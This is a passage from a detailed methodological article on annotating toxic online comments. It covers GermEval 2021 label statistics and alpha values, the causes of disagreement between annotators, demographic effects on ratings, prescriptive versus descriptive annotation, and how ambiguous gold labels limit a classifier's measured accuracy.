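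Risch and colleagues then removed 148 of the 1,092 comments to bring the test set's mix of labels closer to that of the training set. Toxic comments fell from 504 to 350, which is 154 fewer, although only 148 comments were removed, and non-toxic comments rose from 588 to 594. Either at least six labels also changed or one of the counts is wrong. In either case, nearly all the removed comments must have been toxic. The final test set is 37.1% toxic because the organisers adjusted it, so that figure doesn't show how toxic the 2020 discussions were.

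### No alpha for the main labels

Risch and colleagues write that their table covers the reliability of both the main categories and the features, but it contains no alpha for "toxic", "engaging" or "fact-claiming". Two participating teams used the feature values instead. Schaefer and Stede, in *UPAppliedCL at GermEval 2021*, list agreement of 0.73 to 0.90 for toxic comments, 0.71 to 1.0 for engaging ones and 0.73 to 0.84 for fact-claiming ones. Tran and Kruschwitz (2021), in *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021*, describe alpha as a check on the reliability of each task, then quote ranges for groups of features. Both teams probably worked from an earlier description of the data, because they mention threats of violence and mediation, which have no row in the organisers' table.

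The alpha of a main label can lie well outside the range of its features' alphas. In an invented example, two annotators judge 100 comments for two features, insults and discrediting, and either feature makes a comment toxic. For each feature, the annotators agree that it is present in 10 comments and disagree about another 10.

| | They disagree about both features on the same 10 comments | They disagree about each feature on different comments |
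|---|---|---|
| Alpha for "insult" | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Alpha for "discrediting" | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Both call the comment toxic | 30 | 20 |
| Only one calls it toxic | 0 | 20 |
| Neither calls it toxic | 70 | 60 |
| **Alpha for "toxic"** | **1.00** | **0.53** |

In the middle column, whenever one annotator marks an insult that the other doesn't, the other marks an attempt to discredit someone, so they agree that the comment is offensive and disagree only about the type of offence. In the right-hand column, whenever one annotator marks an insult or a discrediting remark that the other doesn't, the other finds nothing wrong with the comment.

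Real annotators will fall somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of comments are toxic, each because of one of seven equally common features. Annotators notice that feature 90% of the time and wrongly mark each absent feature 0.3% of the time. If the errors are independent, alpha is 0.83 for each feature and 0.80 for "toxic". A value of about 0.80 for "toxic" in the 2019 data would therefore be unsurprising, but this is a guess. Only the organisers have the individual judgements, so only they could calculate the actual value, by deriving the main labels separately for each annotator in the overlap sample.

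### When one feature is enough

The one-feature rule lets annotators agree that a comment is toxic even when they disagree about why. Bornheim and colleagues quote a toxic comment whose writer could not bear a politician's brazen, arrogant grin. One annotator might mark it as an insult and another as discrediting, but either label would make it toxic. Annotators also don't have to weigh a comment's good and bad qualities against each other.

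When a single marked feature is enough to assign a label, false alarms add up. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks each of the seven toxic features on 2% of clean comments, independently of the others. The chance that a clean comment gets none of the seven marks is 0.98⁷, or 0.868, so the annotator wrongly labels about 13% of clean comments toxic. The engaging label also has seven features, so its false-alarm rate would be the same. The fact-claiming label has two, so its rate would be about 4%.

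The published alphas give an idea of whether 2% is realistic. If all disagreement about a feature came from independent false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be

(1 − α) × p

where p is the share of comments that annotators mark with the feature. For discrediting in 2019, this is 0.17 × 0.11, or 1.9%. For discrimination it is only 0.5%. Together, the seven features would wrongly make up to 7.5% of clean comments toxic in 2019. In 2020, the six features with a published alpha would do this to up to 14%, and sarcasm alone would account for about half.

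These figures are probably too high, because annotators also disagree when one of them misses a feature that is present. False alarms may also occur together, for instance when an annotator marks the same biting remark as both sarcasm and discrediting, which would reduce the number of comments affected. However, the figures leave out mistakes that annotators share, which alpha cannot detect.

Most main labels depend on a single feature, which makes them sensitive to such mistakes. The 1,122 toxic comments from 2019 have 1,577 toxic features in total. That is only 455 more features than comments, so at least 667 comments (59%) have just one. Likewise, at least 82% of engaging comments have only one engaging feature. If one person labelled each comment outside the overlap sample, as is usual, that person changing their mind about one feature could reverse the main label of any of these comments.

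The rule also gives every feature the same weight. Using capitals twice makes a comment as toxic as condemning an entire ethnic group does, and a polite greeting makes it as engaging as a careful argument does. For example, the invented comment "Good evening to the whole team. Tonight was BORING, really BORING" is toxic because of the capitals and engaging because of the greeting if the published definitions are read literally, though few moderators would want to remove or highlight it.

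Publishing the features would help more than requiring two of them for a toxic label, which would remove at least 667 of the 1,122 toxic labels. If the features were published, a newspaper that doesn't mind capitals could ignore them and use the rest.

### Several labels, or none

Bornheim and colleagues report that 33% of the training comments have none of the three labels and 24% have more than one. Combined with the share of each label, these figures imply that about 4% have all three. The shares of toxic, engaging and fact-claiming comments are 34.6%, 26.7% and 34.0%, which add up to 95.3%. Since 67% of comments have at least one label, second and third labels make up the other 28.3 percentage points. Second labels account for 24 of these, and third labels for the remaining 4 or so.

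Morgan and colleagues counted every combination of labels and found that 134 comments, or 4.1%, had all three. The last column shows how many comments each combination would have if the three labels were independent.

| Labels | Comments | Share | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,074 | 33% | 1,027 |
| Toxic only | 739 | 23% | 543 |
| Engaging only | 239 | 7% | 373 |
| Fact-claiming only | 406 | 13% | 529 |
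| Toxic and engaging | 89 | 3% | 197 |
| Toxic and fact-claiming | 160 | 5% | 280 |
| Engaging and fact-claiming | 403 | 12% | 192 |
| All three | 134 | 4% | 102 |

The engaging and fact-claiming categories overlap most. Of the 865 engaging comments, 537 (62%) also make factual claims, compared with 24% of the other comments. Bornheim and colleagues note that the two labels seem correlated and that a classifier could use this.

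Part of the correlation comes from the annotation scheme. One of the features that make a comment engaging is "additional information", and one of the two that make it fact-claiming is "provision of evidence". The organisers' table defines both in the same words, as information that a writer cites to support a personal opinion. Both occur in 184 training comments with an alpha of 0.84, and in 37 of the 2020 comments with an alpha of 0.85. Two separate features are unlikely to match on all of these, so the organisers apparently used one feature for both labels, unless they copied a row of the table by mistake.

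If it is one feature, 184 of the 537 comments that are both engaging and fact-claiming have both labels by design. Leaving those comments out weakens the correlation but does not remove it. Of the remaining 3,060 comments, 353 have both labels, compared with about 205 expected if the labels were independent. This overlap is unsurprising, since people who give reasons for an opinion often state facts.

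The shared feature also makes some comments fact-claiming even though annotators found no checkable factual assertion in them. They found factual assertions in 1,013 comments and evidence in 184, but only 1,103 comments are fact-claiming. So 94 comments must have both features, and the other 90 comments with evidence, nearly half of the 184, are fact-claiming only because they cite information. Someone using the label to choose comments for fact-checking would probably want to look at those 90 first.

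A disagreement about cited information can also count twice. If one annotator sees cited information in a comment and another doesn't, and the comment has no other relevant features, they differ on both "engaging" and "fact-claiming". With three labels, this one disagreement produces a Hamming distance of 2/3.

### Comments that are both toxic and engaging

In the training data, 223 comments (6.9%) are both toxic and engaging, compared with about 299 if the two labels were independent. Only 20% of toxic comments are engaging, compared with 30% of other comments. This differs from Kolhatkar and Taboada's finding that constructive comments were nearly as likely as others to be toxic to some degree. The definitions also differ, so the results don't contradict each other.

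Morgan and colleagues' counts also show how factual claims change the picture:

| | Toxic comments that are engaging | Other comments that are engaging |
|---|---|---|
| With a factual claim | 134 of 294 (46%) | 403 of 809 (50%) |
| Without a factual claim | 89 of 828 (11%) | 239 of 1,313 (18%) |

Among comments that make factual claims, toxic ones are engaging nearly as often as non-toxic ones, and the small gap could be due to chance. The gap among comments without factual claims is too large to be due to chance. Toxic comments are less often engaging overall partly because fewer of them make factual claims (26%, compared with 38% of non-toxic comments). If toxic comments made factual claims as often as non-toxic ones, and nothing else changed, about 24% of them would be engaging instead of 20%.

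The invented comment about the night buses would belong with the 134 comments that have all three labels, because it contains an insult, an argument and a claim that someone could check (the two million a year).

Bornheim and colleagues quote a comment about housing labelled as engaging and fact-claiming. The commenter first remarks that somebody is going round in circles, then explains that landlords can add 7% to the rent because the market puts them in a strong position. One annotator could reasonably hear only impatience in the opening remark, but another could hear mockery and mark it as sarcasm, which alone would have added the toxic label.

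The test set has fewer comments that are both toxic and engaging than the discussions it came from. When the organisers reduced the test set, the number of engaging comments fell by 40. Nearly all the comments they removed were toxic, so most of those 40 must have been both.

A reliability sample of 105 comments that mirrored the training data would contain only about seven that are both toxic and engaging, and about three of those seven would make no factual claim. To find out whether annotators disagree more over comments that are both toxic and engaging, the organisers would need a new sample with perhaps a hundred such comments, each labelled by more than one annotator.

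## Why annotators disagree about toxicity

Annotators disagree about toxic labels for five main reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A larger reliability sample would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not explain it.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The simplest cause of disagreement is a careless mistake. A tired annotator might miss the first word of "Nobody here is calling the nurses lazy" and label the comment an insult. The annotator would correct the label on a second reading.

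Even careful annotators can disagree about how to apply a vague rule, such as Dencker and colleagues' rule that insults "typically" count as hateful. If annotators disagree about "The mayor is a clown" but agree once the codebook includes a rule on whether mocking a politician counts, the original wording caused the disagreement.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they lack context. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) quotes a comment that begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." This could be harassment or sardonic without being rude. The comment it answers might make clear which it is, and researchers can test this by showing the discussion to only half of the annotators.

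Other disagreements come from different thresholds or values. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), five people rated a tweet that called someone "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. Presumably all five noticed the insult. If thresholds are the cause, each person should give the tweet the same rating on another day and be similarly strict or lenient about similar comments.

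Finally, two answers can look opposed and both be correct. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) reproduces a Reddit comment about an earthquake in Turkey. Its writer accuses President Erdoğan of building an Islamic state and hopes that Turks will see the disaster as God's punishment and turn back. When three annotators had to name the comment's main toxic implication, one chose harm to Muslim Turks and two chose the conduct of Erdoğan or his government. Annotators who differ in this way will accept each other's answers when they see them.

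A single alpha combines the effects of all these causes. Having annotators label the same comments twice helps separate slips from differences of opinion. Suppose two annotators agree with each other on 70% of comments, but each matches their own earlier labels on about 90%. Slips on 5% of comments would explain the 90%, because two labels match if neither or both are slips (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). If slips were the only problem, the annotators would also match each other about 90% of the time. For agreement to be only 70%, their settled opinions must differ on about a quarter of the comments.

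Annotators who remember their earlier labels will look more consistent than they are. The repeat test also can't show whether disagreement comes from a vague rule or a difference in values, so researchers would still have to change the codebook or ask annotators for their reasons.

Comparing agreement on two labels for the same comments can help to rule out carelessness. Dutta and colleagues gave 50 comments to six people with at least five years' experience of subjective annotation. Their alpha was 0.27 for toxicity and 0.59 for profanity. For four people with one year's experience, alpha was 0.40 for toxicity and 0.81 for profanity. Careless annotators would have missed swear words too, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement on toxicity.

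### Annotators classify their own disagreements

Schouten and colleagues had annotators explain their disagreements. Their dataset contains Reddit threads in six languages, linked to events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 comments for training. Three human annotators per language labelled the test set of just under 3,000 comments. The annotators saw the original post, if it had text, and a chain of replies with one comment highlighted.

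Four yes/no questions come first:

- Might someone perceive the comment as toxic, polarising or negative toward a person or group?
- Does it answer the previous comment with an argument for another view?
- Is it toxic only because of inappropriate words, such as slurs or name-calling?
- Does it have a toxic implication?

The annotation ends early if a comment is neither toxic nor a counterargument, if it is merely inappropriate, or if the annotator finds no toxic implication. Otherwise, the annotator writes down the main implication and records its subject, any group or person the subject is compared with, and whether the claim is positive or negative. The annotator also records whether the claim concerns a situation, a quality or a behaviour, and whether it refers to the past, present or future. The annotator then answers questions about sarcasm and stereotypes and highlights the relevant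 words. The software turns the answers into a summary sentence, such as "Belgian police had negative behavior". Finally, the annotator estimates how far the author, a typical person and an expert would believe this sentence or want it to be true.

Annotators often disagreed about toxicity even when they could see the thread, so missing context can't be the whole explanation. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, and was 0.35 in English. Kappa was even lower for some later questions, but those values are hard to interpret. For example, kappa for "positive or negative" was −0.02 in Turkish, where it covered only 19 comments and nearly all the answers were "negative".

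To find the causes, the English annotators reread their answers with the others' answers beside them. They corrected their own errors and sorted the disagreements into five kinds:

- **Error:** at least one annotator had made a mistake.
- **Orthogonal:** the different answers were all correct.
- **Conditional:** the disagreement followed from one on an earlier question.
- **Subjective:** the annotators read the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid.
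- **Disjunct:** none of the other descriptions fitted, usually because one annotator rejected another's reading.

They settled the final classification partly by majority vote and partly by discussion, using the summary sentences to compare whole implications. The table shows how often all three annotators agreed, leaving out conditional disagreements:

| Question | Identical answers at first | After correcting errors | After also accepting orthogonal answers |
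|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 68% | 74% | 85% |
| Details of the subject's group | 47% | 49% | 79% |
| Is there a comparison? | 36% | 49% | 72% |
| Compared with whom? (22 comments) | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Details of that group (31 comments) | 65% | 74% | 77% |
| Positive or negative | 55% | 77% | 79% |
| Situation, quality or behaviour | 38% | 49% | 72% |
| Past, present or future | 34% | 38% | 77% |
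| **The whole implication** | **4%** | **11%** | **43%** |

Exact agreement ranged from 34% to 82% across questions. It rose to at least 72% on every question after the annotators set aside errors and orthogonal answers.

The causes differ from question to question. Nearly half of the disagreements over "positive or negative" came from errors, which suggests that the question or the interface confused people. For "past, present or future", most disagreements were orthogonal. Annotators could choose more than one of these answers, so a set distance that gives credit for overlap would suit this question better than exact match.

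Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. In one case, an annotator thought a comment criticised Israel, while another thought it also criticised the country's supporters. In a disjunct case, a comment proposed putting Antifa and the Proud Boys in one jail cell and letting them fight. One annotator saw harm to both groups, while another saw bad behaviour by both.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that many apparent disagreements were not real, and the results for single questions support this. But the last row shows that the annotators still disagreed about some part of the implication on more than half of the comments.

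The analysis covers just 47 of the 499 English comments. The lowest figure, 72%, represents 34 comments, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 83%. The choice of comments limits the result even more, because Schouten and colleagues kept only those on which all three annotators had agreed on the four opening questions, including the one about toxicity. The analysis can therefore explain disagreement over what a toxic comment implies, but not over whether a comment is toxic.

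The annotators also judged their own work, so they may have been generous to colleagues whose answers they had just seen, or too quick to call their own answers defensible. In a stricter test, outsiders would judge the answers without knowing how many annotators had given each one.

### Disagreement on 85% of comments

To study how people judge toxicity, Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and asked each to rate 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and participants saw them without the surrounding discussion. Five people rated each comment.

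The five ratings were not identical on 85% of the comments. Even moderate disagreement can produce a figure this high, because five people have many chances to differ. If each of them independently gave the most common answer 68% of the time, all five would match on only 15% of comments. A choice between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic also counts as a disagreement. Wide splits were much rarer, with 7.5% of comments showing "widespread disagreement" by the measure that Kumar and colleagues used.

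The sample also contains an unusually large share of disputed comments. In a pilot, agreement was 90% on comments that Perspective API had scored below 0.1, but only 65% on those scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Kumar and colleagues then took half of their final sample from comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8. On an ordinary site, where most comments are harmless, the five ratings would match more often.

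When participants all gave a comment the same rating, it was almost always "not at all toxic". This was the median rating for 53% of comments, and 28% of those were unanimous, or 15% of the whole dataset. Participants hardly ever all agreed on any higher level of toxicity.

Participants who found a comment at least slightly toxic also chose one or more reasons: insult, identity attack, profanity, threat or sexual harassment. When all five participants called a comment toxic, they chose identical sets of reasons only 0.4% of the time. Identical sets require agreement across 25 yes/no decisions, one for each participant and reason. Even if each decision matched the usual answer 80% of the time, all 25 would match on only 0.4% of comments.

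Chance-corrected agreement on the reasons was also low, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.10 and a maximum of 0.57 among the groups of five. However, Kumar and colleagues counted participants as agreeing only if they chose identical sets of reasons. For example, participants labelled a comment telling political opponents to "go jump off the Brooklyn Bridge" as both a threat and an identity attack. Someone who ticked only "threat" would have counted as disagreeing, despite choosing one of the same two reasons. Some of the disagreement over reasons is therefore probably the kind that the ToxiREX annotators called orthogonal.

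### Why alphas from different corpora can't be ranked

More training should reduce slips and misunderstandings. For *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) hired six students and trained them in three rounds. The students labelled 11,498 examples from five earlier datasets, including some text written by a language model. Alpha was 0.56 for toxicity, 0.66 for the targeted group and 0.55 for the toxic words. Atil and colleagues conclude that agreement was higher than in previous work, but of the earlier toxicity alphas they list, only those for HateXplain (0.46) and Social Bias Frames (0.51) are lower than theirs, while ToxiGen's (0.64) is higher.

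In *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony. Their annotators looked for intolerance, defined as denying others equal status and refusing to accept different perspectives, cultures or ideas. Alpha was 0.48, even after the researchers revised the codebook and held repeated discussions. They attribute the disagreement to implicit messages, which can span a post's picture, sound and text.

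*TRuST* has the higher alpha, but its annotators probably disagreed more often. About 48% of its examples are toxic, so expected disagreement is 0.499, and an alpha of 0.56 implies that two annotators disagreed on about 22% of examples. In *PoliTok-DE*, 20.5% of the answers were "yes". Expected disagreement is 0.326, and an alpha of 0.48 implies disagreement on about 17% of posts. (The published agreement of 79.7% is a little lower than this implies, perhaps because it counts only posts on which every annotator agreed.)

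If the TikTok annotators still disagreed 17% of the time in a sample that was half intolerant, their alpha would be 0.66, well above the 0.56 in *TRuST*. This assumes that they are equally accurate on intolerant and other posts, which nobody has tested. But it shows that the ranking of the two datasets by alpha could reverse without any change in the annotators.

Researchers also select their material in different ways. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for Kumar and colleagues' data, which is consistent with a sample with many disputed comments.

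| Data | Annotators | Material | Share of positive labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | Six trained students | Five earlier datasets | 48% toxic | α = 0.56 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | One to four per post | Deleted political TikToks | 20.5% intolerant | α = 0.48 |
| Schouten and colleagues, English | Three experts | Reddit threads that GPT-4o had judged toxic | About 41% possibly toxic | κ = 0.35 |
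| Kumar and colleagues | Five crowd workers per comment | Sample weighted toward disputed comments | 47% at least slightly toxic | α = 0.27 |

Ruiz and colleagues chose deleted posts because they expected to find more intolerance in them. Schouten and colleagues asked annotators to mark a comment if it "might" be toxic, which is a broader question than whether it is toxic. To compare two groups of annotators fairly, researchers would need to give both groups the same comments and the same question, then report the share of positive labels in each group.

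### Who the annotators are

If annotators' thresholds and values matter, their beliefs should predict their labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Race made less difference, with an average rating on a five-point scale of 3.85 among Black participants and 3.59 among white ones.

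More conservative participants rated anti-Black posts as less toxic, but they rated posts in African American English and posts with swear words as more toxic. A researcher therefore can't treat an annotator as strict or lenient overall and adjust all their labels in the same direction.

A second study was more like ordinary annotation, with 173 participants, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Participants with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but participants' politics and race were no longer significantly associated with those ratings. The smaller group and shorter attitude questions may have hidden weaker effects.

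*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared US annotators who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither (the comparison group). Each of 25,500 news comments received ratings from five members of each group. The LGBTQ group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only about 4% higher than the comparison group's. The African American group's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from the comparison group's, though it was more likely to mark threats and slightly less likely to mark insults.

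Groups of annotators can give similar toxicity ratings on average and still disagree about particular comments. Each identity group's average rating was at least one point higher or lower than the comparison group's on about 12% of comments. But averages of five ratings can also differ this much by chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two random groups of five would differ by at least one point on more than 10% of comments. Better evidence of a group effect is that 71% of the comments with these gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the averages matched.

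In the same data, Dutta and colleagues found much disagreement within each group. Alpha for toxicity was 0.20 among the African American annotators, 0.27 among the LGBTQ annotators and 0.24 in the comparison group. They also compared agreement between groups with agreement within them, using a measure that equals 1 when people agree with outsiders as much as with their own group. The values ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. Group identity accounts for some of the disagreement, but most of it would remain if a project hired annotators from only one of these groups.

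Annotators' personal experiences can also matter. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic, while people who had witnessed it had 0.78 times the odds. LGBTQ participants had 1.64 times the odds, which would raise a 30% chance of such a rating to 41%. Participants reported their experiences after rating the comments, so the rating task may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

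Whether a group rates comments as more or less toxic than other people do can depend on whom the comments are about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. This is compatible with the findings of Kumar and colleagues, whose participants rated comments on all sorts of subjects, because a group can be more sensitive in general and still find some remarks about itself less toxic than outsiders do.

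Gender may work in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in how often men and women called comments toxic, but *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) identifies gender and ethnicity as consistent sources of polarised ratings. Both findings could hold if men and women flag similar numbers of comments but disagree about which ones are toxic.

Annotators' backgrounds also matter less for some tasks than for others, according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026). In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. Asking about these attitudes is close to asking about toxicity again, so they do little to explain why annotators disagree in the first place.

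The causes of disagreement are hard to separate even with many annotators. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers removed 19 annotators for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same label throughout. This probably removed many mistakes, but someone who sincerely found every conversation safe would also fail the check for repeated labels.

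The majority label from the remaining 104 people differed from an expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts applied a stricter standard, rather than that the differences were random errors. But Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors, poor task design and bad items. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half do not report annotator demographics, so researchers cannot check them for group differences.

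### One rule or many opinions

Researchers have to decide whether they want their labels to reflect different opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. In *prescriptive* annotation, everyone applies one written rule, whatever they think of it. In *descriptive* annotation, people give their own judgement. A newspaper needs prescriptive labels to enforce its comment policy, while a researcher studying which comments offend readers needs descriptive ones.

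Under a prescriptive codebook, disagreement points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the rules. In descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own opinions, disagreement may be the finding, so a low alpha doesn't show that the data are poor. But the results don't distinguish real opinions from slips. Descriptive projects also need many annotators to represent a population. Sap and colleagues had 641 people, but could show them only 15 posts.

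Röttger and colleagues tested the two approaches on the same 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators assigned at random to three groups of 20:

| What annotators received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about hate speech criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

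The short definition did not help. Annotators who received it also disagreed on much the same posts as those who gave personal opinions, so they probably relied on their own views. Many codebooks offer little more than such a definition.

The detailed guidelines made annotators agree more on which posts were hateful without greatly changing how many they marked. The published figures imply that about 20% of judgements were "hateful" in the groups without these guidelines and about 17% in the group with them, so prevalence can't explain the jump in agreement to 0.78.

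This is the best evidence that better guidelines can resolve disagreement. The trained coders in GermEval 2021 also reached high alphas when looking for narrow features. Röttger and colleagues stress that written rules also let readers see the standard behind a label and object to it. Readers can't do this when annotators rely on private judgement.

The same experiment also supports the view that guidelines hide disagreement. Annotators were assigned their instructions at random, so those with detailed guidelines would probably have been as divided as the others if asked for their opinions. The guidelines gave them a common rule to apply, which is different from persuading them that the posts were or weren't hateful. A kappa of 0.78 doesn't show that the rule is good or that the people the posts attack would accept it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the rules may leave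 out the beliefs of minorities.

Guidelines also have limits. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Ruiz and colleagues still had an alpha of 0.48 after revising their codebook, though they don't report the value before the revisions. Guidelines can't make up for an earlier comment that annotators never saw, and forcing annotators to choose between two correct answers would produce agreement by discarding information.

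Hiding annotators' opinions is a problem when the labels are presented as a measure of opinion. If a newspaper bans personal insults, an annotator who thinks "clown" is harmless should still mark it, and the resulting agreement is useful. But the newspaper would be wrong to present that label as evidence that readers find the comment toxic. *Web(er) of Hate* accepts a single gold label for data with prescriptive guidelines but calls it counterproductive for data meant to capture a range of judgements.

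Röttger and colleagues are most critical of projects that never choose between the approaches. Labels from these projects neither apply one rule consistently nor represent a known group's opinions. A project that needs both could ask annotators whether each comment in its overlap sample breaks the rule and whether they personally find it toxic. If annotators agree on the rule but differ in their own views, the codebook works and the difference in values is still visible. If they also disagree about the rule, the researchers should check for annotator mistakes, gaps in the wording and missing context before attributing the disagreement to values.

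## How ambiguous gold labels limit a classifier's measured accuracy

To test a classifier, researchers usually need one correct answer, or gold label, for each comment, even when annotators disagree. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that this practice treats variation between annotators as noise and assumes that a correct answer exists. When a comment divides people, its gold label depends partly on who judged it, which a classifier cannot predict from the text. This puts a ceiling on measured accuracy, which is the highest score any classifier could expect against a given set of gold labels.

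### From several votes to one label

A majority vote records the winning label but not how many annotators chose it. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. A randomly chosen panel of three would still label it "not toxic" 35% of the time, because that is how often at least two of its members would come from the other 40%.

In adjudication, two annotators label each comment and a third person decides the ones they disagree on. If the adjudicator judges like the other annotators, this gives the same label as a majority vote of three, since a third vote matters only when the first two differ. But often one senior person adjudicates the whole dataset, as the leader of the data collection did for Dencker and colleagues' Danish comments. The labels on disputed comments then reflect that person's standard, and readers can't see which comments were disputed unless the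 researchers publish the original votes.

When only one annotator labels each comment, nobody can tell which labels other annotators would have disputed. If the same person labels every comment, the labels at least follow one standard, which a classifier can learn. If several people divide the comments among themselves, each label also depends on who assigned it.

Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately used very few annotators for *TOXIFRENCH*, a dataset of 53,622 comments from French forums. They argue that majority votes smooth out minority perspectives, and accept that their labels represent "a deliberate, non-neutral viewpoint".

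### The best possible score

For a yes/no label, let q be the share of annotators who would choose the more common answer for a given comment, so q ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1. Assume that annotators judge independently and that the classifier sees only the comment.

- Two random annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they can both choose the more common answer or both choose the other one.
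- A classifier that predicts the more common answer matches a random annotator with probability q. The opposite prediction would match with probability 1 − q, so no classifier can do better on average.
- A majority of three annotators picks the more common answer with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

Now take an invented dataset in which q is 0.95 for 70% of the comments and 0.60 for the other 30%:

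| | Clear comments (q = 0.95) | Ambiguous comments (q = 0.60) | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.0% |
| Best classifier matches one random annotator | 95.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% |
| Best classifier matches a majority of three | 99.3% | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Best classifier matches a majority of five | 99.9% | 68.3% | 90.4% |
| Best classifier matches a majority of eleven | 100.0% | 75.3% | 92.6% |

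If half of all judgements are "toxic", expected disagreement is 0.50 and alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.50 = 0.58. Many published toxicity datasets have a similar or lower alpha.

The classifier in this table always gives the answer that most people would give. When the gold label is the majority vote of three annotators, it is still marked wrong on 11.1% of comments, and the ambiguous 30% of comments account for 95% of those errors. A real classifier with 85% accuracy on these gold labels would therefore be about four points below the best possible score of 88.9%.

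Adding annotators raises the accuracy ceiling. With hundreds of votes per comment, the majority label would almost always match the answer most people would give, and the ceiling would approach 100%, even though 40% of people would still disagree with the gold label of each ambiguous comment.

Researchers can also raise the ceiling on measured accuracy by dropping comments on which the annotators disagreed. Keeping only the comments on which three annotators all agreed would raise it to 97%, but would remove 32% of all comments and 72% of the ambiguous ones. Users would still post ambiguous comments.

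The ceiling is an average, so a classifier can exceed it by luck. On the 944 comments in the GermEval test set, luck could move an expected accuracy of 88.9% by two points in either direction. A classifier that was given the identity of each comment's annotators could also exceed the ceiling by learning how they tend to label.

### Does agreement between annotators cap accuracy?

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a classifier's score. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made this their main hypothesis, though they called the limit approximate. They compared alpha between annotators with alpha for a classifier on tweets in 13 languages. Menzner and Leidner, however, warn that agreement alone does not set an upper limit for a classifier.

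In the invented dataset, the annotators agree 79% of the time, but the best classifier matches a random annotator 84.5% of the time. When two annotators are compared, either of them may give the less common answer. The classifier never does, so its comparisons contain only one source of deviation. For a single comment, its advantage is

q − [q² + (1 − q)²] = (1 − q)(2q − 1)

This is never negative. It is zero when annotators all agree or split evenly, and it reaches 12.5 percentage points when q is 0.75.

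A dataset's overall agreement, A, therefore gives a range for the ceiling against a random annotator:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

The ceiling on accuracy equals the agreement rate A if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every comment. It reaches its upper limit if all comments are equally ambiguous. Agreement of 79% therefore puts the ceiling between 79% and 88%. When the two labels are equally common and annotators have an alpha of α with each other, the best classifier's alpha with one of them lies between α and √α. For an alpha of 0.58, that range is 0.58 to 0.76, and in the invented dataset the value is 0.69.

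*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reaches the same conclusion by simulation. Two artificial annotators judged items with a single numerical feature. The higher its value, the more likely each annotator was to say "yes". Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a classifier learned from the combined labels. Both annotators and the classifier then labelled another 100 items.

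Over 100 runs, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the classifier and an annotator. The corresponding F1 averages were 0.58 and 0.67. The formulas above give kappas of about 0.17 and 0.35 for this set-up, so the classifier did about as well as any classifier could.

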